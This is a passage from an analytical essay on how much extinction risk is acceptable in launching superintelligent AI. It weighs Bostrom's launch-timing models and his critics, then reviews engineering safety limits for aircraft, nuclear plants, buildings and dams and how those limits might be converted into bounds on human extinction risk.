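The limit depends less on the 1,400 years people would live if the gamble succeeded than on how long they would live without it. Raising the 1,400 years to a million would only move the limit from 97% to just under 100%. But if ordinary medical research would soon give everyone 700 years, the limit would fall to 50%, and at 1,300 years it would be 7%. Several forum commenters complained that Bostrom pays too little attention to other ways of extending life, such as research on ageing or preserving people's brains until someone can revive them. He does consider faster medical progress, and says it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if we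 became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years.

The 97% limit also depends on counting every year of life as equally valuable, however long someone has already lived and however far ahead the year lies. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, even with $10,000 added to the prize. Yet under the formula, the flip without the money is as good as refusing, so the $10,000 would make it better. To allow for diminishing returns to long life, he sets γ to 0.26, a fairly mild value from health economics. With this value, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times, and the limit falls only to 93%.

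Discounting the future makes a bigger difference. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Most of the 1,400 years then count for very little because they are so far away.

### How long to wait for a safer version

Bostrom is mainly concerned with when to gamble. In his basic timing model, people now alive face a constant death rate of 2.5% a year until launch, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life. Safety research reduces the danger by a fixed percentage each year.

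The best time to launch is when the added safety from waiting no longer makes up for the people who die during the wait. Write m₀ for the death rate before launch, m₁ for the rate after a success, and r for the continuous rate at which the danger falls. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research reduces the danger by 5% a year, this threshold is 32%. At that level of risk, waiting another year would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But each person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a 68% chance of a very long life, which lowers their overall chance of one by about 1.7 points. The table applies the formula to several rates of progress.

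| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, the risk soon falls low enough to launch. Even then, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still far higher than any engineer would accept.

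The model doesn't lead to endless delay as long as research keeps lowering the risk. A forum commenter worried that it could, because if the best wait is three years today, a new calculation next year, counting only people alive then, might give three years again. But the threshold stays where it is while the risk falls towards it, so a year from now the best wait would be two years.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects progress to be fastest soon after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. After perhaps a year, researchers would have solved the easiest problems and progress would slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow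 to berth". If tests can also reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than on a fixed date.

He also warns that a real pause could backfire by driving the work underground or into military programmes, discrediting later warnings if nothing goes wrong, or turning into a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

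### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He objects that the paper counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to the vast number of people who might live in the future, and that it counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. Häggström wants future generations to exist, for example, and the calculation leaves that preference out. Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent, which is a separate question from how large the risk may be.

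Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%. Some might refuse because they don't believe anyone could live that long, others because they don't want to. But if they don't want to, Bostrom's formula gives too much weight to the gain.

In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue the person-affecting view was correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible position. He added that governments care much more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive lives well.

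A little concern for future people can justify a much later launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best launch date for people now alive is then after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%, and it gives them an average of 774 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%. They would lose so little by waiting because their life expectancy changes slowly near the best launch date.

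Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could be the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. A commenter pointed out that the model would then also favour killing 97% of people now so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The gamble looks even worse than this massacre to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the massacre would leave 240 million people who could have children and rebuild, while a 97% risk of extinction would probably leave nobody.

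Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97% if its assumptions hold, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits, so he went on to build more complicated ones. He also said that deliberately killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to the unequal outcome of such a lottery. These replies explain why the massacre might be especially wrong, but they don't address the commenter's point about what only extinction would destroy, because Bostrom's more complicated models still include only people now alive.

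Jones's model has the same limitation. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of the population dying, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risks of individual death and extinction affect people's impatience, identifies one difference between them. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

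### When the alternative is later instead of never

If humanity will gamble eventually, gambling sooner gains only the time that a delay would have taken. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how little that time is worth on the total view, but he reached a very different conclusion for people now alive.

Bostrom began with an argument for speed. If humanity could one day settle the thousands of galaxies around our own, each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, even without counting digital minds. But that is a tiny share of the lives that could be lived. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years hardly shortens the time humanity could spend among them, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

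Dividing both halves of that comparison by ten million gives a price for one year, though Bostrom doesn't state it himself. A year's delay costs about a billionth of a billion-year future, so arriving a year earlier justifies at most about one in a billion of extra extinction risk. This is nine nines. Hurrying by ten years would justify one in 100 million, or eight nines. The calculation assumes that:

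- humanity's future ends at the same date whether or not it waits
- every year of that future is equally valuable
- the full benefit still arrives after the delay
- waiting brings no danger of its own

The last assumption is the most fragile. Even natural hazards might cause extinction with a probability approaching 1 in 870,000 a year, which is over a thousand times the fraction of the future lost to the delay itself. If success would remove those hazards, they alone would justify more hurry. Ord's estimates imply a much larger risk of existential catastrophe from everything except AI, about 7% over the century or 0.07% a year. If success would end that danger, each year of waiting would lose about 0.07% of the future, and the most extra risk worth taking to avoid a year's wait would also be about 0.07%, or just over three nines of safety. Discounting also justifies more hurry, because someone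 who cares 1% less about each successive year loses about 1% of the future's value by postponing all of it for a year.

For people now alive, delay is also far more harmful. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If success would have saved all of them, gambling a year earlier justifies an extra risk to everyone of up to 0.8%. This limit doesn't come from Bostrom's paper either. It assumes that success would end almost all deaths at once, that every death counts equally regardless of age, and that only people now alive count. If success would prevent only half of those deaths, the limit would be 0.4%.

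This death rate is less than a third of the 2.5% in Bostrom's timing model. He uses a constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, but real death rates are low among the young and rise steeply with age. His model therefore has about 200 million people dying in the first year of a delay. With today's actual rate and safety improving by 5% a year, the risk threshold for launching would be 12% instead of 32%. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, so for a delay of a decade or two the right threshold is between those figures. The case for a short delay is therefore stronger than Bostrom's table suggests.

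How long it is worth waiting depends on how much is lost with each year of delay. Suppose the gamble now carries a 10% risk of extinction and research can cut that risk tenfold every decade. Waiting makes sense until the benefit of another year's risk reduction is smaller than the loss from another year's delay.

| Who counts, and what waiting costs | Cost of a year's delay | Best wait | Risk at launch |
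|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, waiting is safe | 1 in a billion | 74 years | 1 in 230 million |
| Total view, success would end a risk of 7% a century | 0.07% | 15 years | 0.3% |
| Only people now alive | 0.8% | 5 years | 3% |

On all three sets of assumptions, waiting is better than accepting the 10% risk today, even though a gamble that doubled the value of the future would pass the break-even test at any risk below 50%. But waiting helps only while research keeps reducing the risk, and Jones points out that there may come a time when nobody can reduce it any further. If research stalled with the risk still at 3%, humanity would again have to choose between gambling and never gambling.

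## Where engineering reliability standards come from

Weighing the loss against the gain gives limits on acceptable risk that range from one in a billion to 97%, depending on whose lives count and what success would bring. Engineers already work to numerical limits on lethal failures, and some people would rather borrow one of those than calculate a new one. The best known is the one in a billion, or nine nines, that aircraft designers use. Regulators meant something much narrower by this figure than the chance of a crash that aviation accepts, though the two are easily confused.

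### The aircraft rule

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of airliner in the United States, it has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the aircraft's systems are safe enough. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), FAA advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes the usual way to do this. The manufacturer starts by listing failure conditions, each of which combines a specific way systems can fail with the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The severity of that effect determines how often the condition may occur.

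| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency in words | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people besides the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
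| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Each class above "minor" allows a hundredth of the probability allowed for the class below it. The top class covers any fault that would kill two or more people, so a fault that would kill 500 has the same limit as one that would kill two.

Engineers calculate the average probability of a failure per flight hour by dividing its chance of occurring during a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. If a fault can occur only on landing, with a chance of five in a billion, it counts as one in a billion per hour on a five-hour flight. The limits are approximate, so the FAA may accept a calculated result of three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion.

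In words, "extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. The numerical limit doesn't always ensure this. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, a condition exactly at the limit has a 6% chance of occurring at least once. With 10,000 aircraft, the chance is 45%. The safety engineer Phil Koopman (2024), in the mailing-list message *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, suspects that growing fleets and more complex aircraft could have made the limit 10 to 100 times too permissive for its intended aim.

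### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The number goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were working out how to certify Concorde. According to the FAA, they and their successors reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, so in a new design all systems together should cause no more than one in ten million hours.
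3. An aircraft has at most about 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so each may have a hundredth of that allowance, or one in a billion.

The regulators added the last step because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the target for all systems together until someone had analysed every system and added up the results. With a fixed share for each condition, engineers could check them one at a time. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the European version of the guidance, calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate from all causes when the regulators began.

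The aim of this derivation was to make systems in new aircraft no more dangerous than those in existing ones, and nobody put a value on passengers' lives or on the benefits of flying. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. It also warns that the numbers are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

### The rules beside the number

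A manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA with a calculation alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if its calculated probability is far below one in a billion. Failures with a common cause count as a single failure, so two pumps provide no protection against the loss of a power supply they share. The FAA allows exceptions only in cases such as a failure so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen.

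Backups can fail without anyone noticing. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the circular, the FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit the rest. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, the main system may fail no more than once in a million hours, so that the chance of losing both is at most one in a billion per hour.

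The number also covers only hazards that engineers can treat statistically, such as worn parts. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. Nobody can test complex software in every possible state, so the FAA relies largely on a disciplined development process. A calculation that puts the probability of a failure condition at one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the condition can occur.

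### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulators limit both damage to the reactor and harm to people nearby. Under the safety goals the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile. At the accidental death rates of the 1980s, the added risk could be at most about one in two million a year. A similar goal for cancer, covering people within ten miles, comes to about one in 500,000 a year.

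The Commission's staff also use a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. This figure is much higher because core damage can happen without killing anyone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The limit is one in 100,000 for a large release early in an accident, before people nearby have had time to leave.

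Britain's figures came from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk to individuals and society was tolerable, and HSE (1988) did so in a document on nuclear power. Under the British limits, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million (summarised in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Between those figures, the operator must show that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable.

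Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also uses a sliding scale like the aircraft rule. Under its targets, a fault that happens more often than once in 1,000 years should expose a person outside the site to no more than 1 millisievert of radiation, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. For faults rarer than once in 10,000 years, the targets allow up to 100 millisieverts.

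### Buildings

The American standard for structural loads, ASCE 7-22, sets targets for the yearly chance of structural failure based on how a building is used and how it might fail. For an ordinary house or office, the target is about three in 100,000 if the failure would be gradual and local, and seven in ten million if it would be sudden and widespread. For hospitals and other essential buildings, the target for a sudden and widespread failure is at most one in ten million.

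These targets exclude earthquakes, for which the same standard generally sets a target of a 1% chance that an ordinary building will collapse in 50 years. That is about one in 5,000 a year, almost 300 times the target for a sudden and spreading failure under ordinary loads. Collapse in an earthquake is no less dangerous for the people inside, but making every building able to withstand the strongest possible earthquake would be extremely expensive.

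### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk doesn't control how many people die together. Suppose 1,000 people live near a factory and each has a one in a million chance per year of dying in an accident there. If accidents kill one person at a time, one resident will die every 1,000 years on average. If the only possible accident kills everyone, it will happen once every million years on average and kill all 1,000. Each resident's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths per year (the probability of an accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill).

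Regulators therefore set separate limits for large accidents. In Britain, HSE guidance from 2001 treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) are stricter. For accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people, they set an upper level of one in 100,000 a year and an objective of one in ten million a year.

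Other limits vary with the number of deaths. The US Bureau of Reclamation has used a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year for its dams, so an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. A Dutch guideline for industrial sites requires such an accident to be 100 times less likely.

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit, US dams | Expected deaths a year | Yearly limit, Dutch industrial sites | Expected deaths a year |
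|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The Dutch guideline treats 1,000 deaths in one accident as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. One argument for this is that a disaster can destroy a whole community and overwhelm its hospitals. But the guideline could also lead a government to prevent one rare disaster when the same money would save more people from ordinary accidents. Regulators drew up both guidelines for town-scale accidents, so applying them to eight billion deaths requires a further argument.

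### Putting the figures side by side

| Standard | What it counts | Whom it protects | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, one failure condition | Catastrophic failure | People on board, and others at risk | Flight hour | 1 in 1 billion |
| Aircraft, all systems together | Catastrophic failure | The same people | Flight hour | 1 in 10 million (basis of the rule) |
| US nuclear, reactor | Core damage | The public, indirectly | Reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
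| US nuclear, people nearby | Early death from an accident | Average person within a mile | Year | About 1 in 2 million |
| UK nuclear, individual | Death from an accident | Any person off the site | Year | 1 in 10,000 (upper level), 1 in 1 million (objective) |
| UK nuclear, society | Accident killing 100 or more | The public as a whole | Year | 1 in 100,000 (upper level), 1 in 10 million (objective) |
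| US ordinary building | Sudden, spreading structural failure | People in and around it | Year | 7 in 10 million |
| US hospital | Sudden, spreading structural failure | People who depend on it | Year | 1 in 10 million |

Much of the reason aviation's standard looks by far the strictest is that it is stated per flight hour. If an airliner's systems together have a one in ten million chance of catastrophic failure per hour, and it flies 4,000 hours a year, its yearly chance of such a failure is 1 in 2,500, four times the American limit for core damage. A passenger who flies 50 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 from those systems, between the two British figures for living near a nuclear plant.

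### What the figures rest on

Past experience shaped most of these figures, so they are only as strict as the practice people had already accepted. The aircraft rule started from the accident rate of the 1960s, and the American nuclear goals are set relative to the other risks a plant's neighbours face. The engineers who set the targets for buildings estimated how reliable existing designs were, then chose numbers that would keep roughly that level of safety.

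Standards also depend on cost, as the weaker target for earthquakes shows. An industry can meet a strict limit more easily if it can test parts cheaply, add backups and learn from minor failures. A low figure may therefore reflect what engineers can achieve more than how bad the accident would be.

Public tolerance is harder to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat tolerable risk as a social and political question that depends on who faces the risk and who benefits. People seem to tolerate road deaths more readily than air or rail deaths. They may also want machines to be far safer than people. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers.

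Koessler and colleagues add that a numerical limit already reflects an ethical view, though regulators rarely state which. This view focuses on outcomes and general welfare more than on consent or whether the people at risk share in the benefits. Some limits do account for fairness, such as the stricter ones for American oil and gas facilities that endanger schools, hospitals or prisons.

### The duty to go below the limit

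British law requires employers to consider reducing risks further even when they already meet a numerical limit. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation explains that both phrases involve weighing a risk against what it would take to reduce it. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported tunnel wall collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

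Suppose a plant has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people, and a new safety valve would halve that chance for 40 years. The valve would prevent 0.02 expected deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the operator has to fit the valve if it costs less than £400,000. A real calculation would also count injuries, evacuations and contaminated land, which could justify a much more expensive valve.

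This duty applies even when the risk is already below the limit, though regulators seldom press for further reductions once it is very low. An upper level of one in 10,000 is also not necessarily a strict limit. In *The new safety assessment principles*, the consultancy Risktec explains that since a revision in 2006, British nuclear operators may exceed most of the upper levels if they can make an extremely strong case that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable.

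Many people in the industry think the duty has become too burdensome. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, reported widespread calls to reconsider how regulators apply it, especially what "reasonably practicable" means. In July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed replacing its numerical targets with "risk indicators" and its objectives with "regulatory focus levels". It expects to publish the final version in December, according to Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026). The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), also advises inspectors that where the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, they may concentrate on the hazard itself. This would mean asking how much harm an accident could do and what protections exist against it, and relying less on estimates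 of its likelihood.

### How real accidents compare with the targets

Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or roughly one per 14 million flight hours if the average flight lasted two and a half hours. That rate, which includes accidents caused by pilot error and bad weather, was lower than the one in ten million that British regulators had allowed for systems alone. If every airliner had 100 catastrophic failure conditions at the limit, systems would cause about ten disasters a year. Most conditions must therefore be much rarer than the rule allows, or aircraft must have far fewer than 100 of them.

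A good overall safety record can hide a failure condition that occurs far more often than its limit allows. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor led automatic software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to react correctly within seconds. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so MCAS was allowed to rely on one sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by engineers failing to check that a system met its requirements. The requirements were wrong, usually because someone had overlooked or misjudged a hazard.

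Something similar nearly happened to the Citicorp Center in New York. In 1978, the engineer who had designed its structure discovered that diagonal winds could bring the tower down. If a power cut had disabled the device that steadied it, a storm of the kind that hits the city about once every 16 years would have been enough to topple it. Builders had bolted joints that he had meant them to weld, and his original calculations had not properly covered diagonal winds. Welders secretly strengthened the joints at night.

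The nuclear record is closer to its target. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. At the American limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect two meltdowns. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so it makes more sense to count accidents than cores. If we expected two accidents, the chance of three or more would still be about one in three, so we can't tell from this record whether the industry as a whole has met a target of four nines.

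## Converting an engineering standard into a limit on extinction risk

Engineers set their limits for particular accidents, such as a failed flight control or a leak from a waste store, that kill between one person and a few thousand. Anyone who applies such a limit to human extinction has to allow for far more deaths and usually a longer period of exposure. Depending on the method, the resulting limit ranges from about three nines a year (a 0.1% annual risk) to nearly 23.

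### Copying the number

Suppose a technology runs continuously and has one failure condition that would cause extinction, with a chance of exactly one in a billion per hour. A century has 876,600 hours, so the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,100 per century, and the chance of avoiding it is just over three nines (99.9%). The aircraft rule assumes up to 100 such conditions in one machine. With 100 of them, the chance of extinction rises to about 8% per century. Ord's estimates imply a 7% chance of existential catastrophe from everything except AI, so a technology that met the aircraft rule could roughly double that risk.

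Copying the number also ignores how many people would die. The FAA's most serious class begins at two deaths. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of AI, describes a similar scale from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment. That scale calls any accident with multiple deaths "catastrophic", and any failure less likely than one in ten million a year "incredible". Neither scale has a separate class for the death of a whole city or of all humanity, because the engineers who use them rarely need one.

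### Kent's conversion by expected deaths

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) adjusts for the number of deaths by holding expected deaths constant. He was responding to a debate about whether the RHIC collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn the Earth into more of itself. One group of physicists used the survival of stars under natural collisions to derive a bound on the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, over the collider's ten years of operation. They called this bound "safe and stringent".

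Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and found that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. A second group's most cautious assumptions gave a bound of 1 in 100,000, which allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argues that a bound is reassuring on its own only if we would go ahead knowing the risk was exactly that high, even though the true risk could be zero. He thinks the American government would never have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would have put the limit at around ten deaths or fewer.

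The comparison with 120 certain deaths assumes that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one death, and that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size. If both hold, a risk is negligible only when the expected number of deaths is well below one. With six billion people alive, the probability of extinction must then be well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ (9.8 nines) for the whole experiment.

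Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His view is understandable, since each person's risk would be no greater than an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Contractualists, who don't add different people's complaints together, have no reason to multiply either. But without some multiplication of this kind, a one in 50 million risk to a hermit would be as serious as the same risk to everybody. Safety regulators set stricter limits for large accidents, which shows that they don't treat such risks as equally serious.

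Kent then looks for a limit that regulators already apply. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required stores of solid nuclear waste to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below one in 100,000, and to go on reducing it until it was below one in a million. It also set a separate limit of one in a million for rare natural events that could cause serious harm. Kent takes five deaths as typical of the accidents these rules cover, and converts the stricter figure:

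1. A one in a million yearly chance of killing five people comes to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
2. Dividing by six billion people gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which he rounds to 10⁻¹⁵ a year.
3. If ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

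Kent thinks the risk should be far below even these figures. He accepts that 10⁻²² is controversial, but regards 10⁻¹⁵ as lenient because it includes no extra caution about huge losses. To support counting future lives in full, he notes that the Board required at least as much protection for people in the distant future as for people today. But protecting future people from radiation is different from making sure they exist. Someone with a person-affecting view could accept the Board's rule and still set the limit at 10⁻¹⁵ rather than 10⁻²².

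### Starting from other standards

A different standard would not have changed Kent's result very much. With eight billion people alive, the guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year for American dams becomes a limit of about 10⁻¹³. The British objective for nuclear accidents that would kill 100 people becomes about 10⁻¹⁵. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer estimates that well-run American plants accept a yearly risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 of a single death from any one source, which becomes about 10⁻¹⁴.

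The scaling rule makes a bigger difference. The Dutch guideline for industrial sites, which tightens a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, gives a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year when extended to eight billion deaths. This is stricter than Kent's limit with future lives included, even though it counts only people alive now.

The result also depends on how much activity we compare the gamble with. Suppose an airliner carrying 200 people flies continuously, with one failure condition at the aircraft rule's limit. That condition causes about 0.0018 expected deaths a year, which converts to an extinction risk of 2.2 × 10⁻¹³. But the world's airlines fly about 100 million hours a year. If all their aircraft had the same condition at the rule's limit, it would cause 20 expected deaths a year, which converts to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The second limit on extinction risk is over 11,000 times higher than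 the first, although both come from the same aircraft rule.

Kent compares the risk of human extinction with the risk from one waste store. This comparison suits a single experiment with modest benefits. A technology that would benefit everyone is more like a whole industry, and societies accept many more deaths from an industry than from any one of its machines.

### Russell's smaller step

The computer scientist Stuart Russell reaches a much looser limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he told Damian Whitworth (2025) that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

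Russell's limit on extinction risk is only ten to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. The two limits would allow the same number of expected deaths only if a meltdown killed between 80 million and 800 million people. If a meltdown killed 1,000, the extinction limit would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ a year to allow the same number of expected deaths. He doesn't explain why he chose a factor of ten to 100.

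His starting figure is also a thousand times stricter than the American core damage limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The same step from the American figure would have given him a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, he asks for proof that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". The American core damage limit is 10,000 times looser.

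A low yearly limit also allows a high total risk if the danger never ends. Russell compares powerful AI to an aircraft that the whole world boards and that never lands. If such a system carried a one in 100 million risk of extinction every year, the total risk would be 1% after a million years and 63% after 100 million. In the collider debate, the physicists with the bound of one in 50 million made a similar mistake. They claimed that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but Kent pointed out that their bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

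Russell also gave a stricter answer in an interview with Handelsblatt (2026). He said a rule is effective only if obeying it necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level would presumably be "zero". Taken literally, a limit of zero rules out every option, including staying on the present course.

### The limits side by side

The table lists these limits with two others that come up in the objections to Kent. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly named a limit for the first atomic bomb tests, and the "asteroid test" compares an artificial risk with a natural one. The figures in the last column hold if the yearly risk stays constant for a century.

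| Basis of the limit | Highest chance of extinction | Nines in that unit | Nines per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft figure copied, 100 failure conditions | 1 in 1,100 per year | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Aircraft figure copied, one failure condition | 1 in 114,000 per year | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Compton | 3 in a million, once only | 5.5 | – |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | 8 to 9 | 6 to 7 |
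| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion per year | 9 | 7 |
| Kent, one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per project | 9.8 | – |
| US dams, same expected deaths | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ per year | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| US refineries, same expected deaths | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Kent, from the waste standard | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 15 | 13 |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² per year | 22 | 20 |
| Dutch guideline extended to everyone | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year | 22.8 | 20.8 |

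### Benefits on both sides

Some people objected that Kent counts the possible harm from a risk but not the benefit of taking it. He calls this partly fair. His comparison with 120 certain deaths does allow for benefits, because anyone who would refuse to run the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people has already considered the potential gain to physics. He adds that a large benefit might justify a risk but could never make it negligible, and the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible.

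Kent also concedes that the collider might lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this, though small, could be much greater than the limit of 10⁻¹⁵. An unforeseen discovery could also do great harm, so he doesn't try to estimate the net effect.

This objection is decisive for a gamble that offers a very large gain. The limit for a waste store reflects the benefits of storing waste, so converting it into a limit on extinction risk assumes that the gamble's benefits are just as modest. Suppose a project would save ten million lives, and extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷. The expected loss would equal the gain at an extinction risk of 10⁻¹⁰, which is a trillion times Kent's limit of 10⁻²². If the risk were just above his limit, someone who kept to it would let ten million people die to avoid an expected loss of about one hundred-thousandth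 of a life.

Kent's conversion provides a test of consistency. If a government makes nuclear companies spend money to remove a few millionths of an expected death, it can't reasonably approve an experiment of similar value that might carry an expected 120 deaths. To find the limit for a project with much larger benefits, we have to value those benefits and calculate the break-even probability of extinction.

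### Whether strict limits would stop progress

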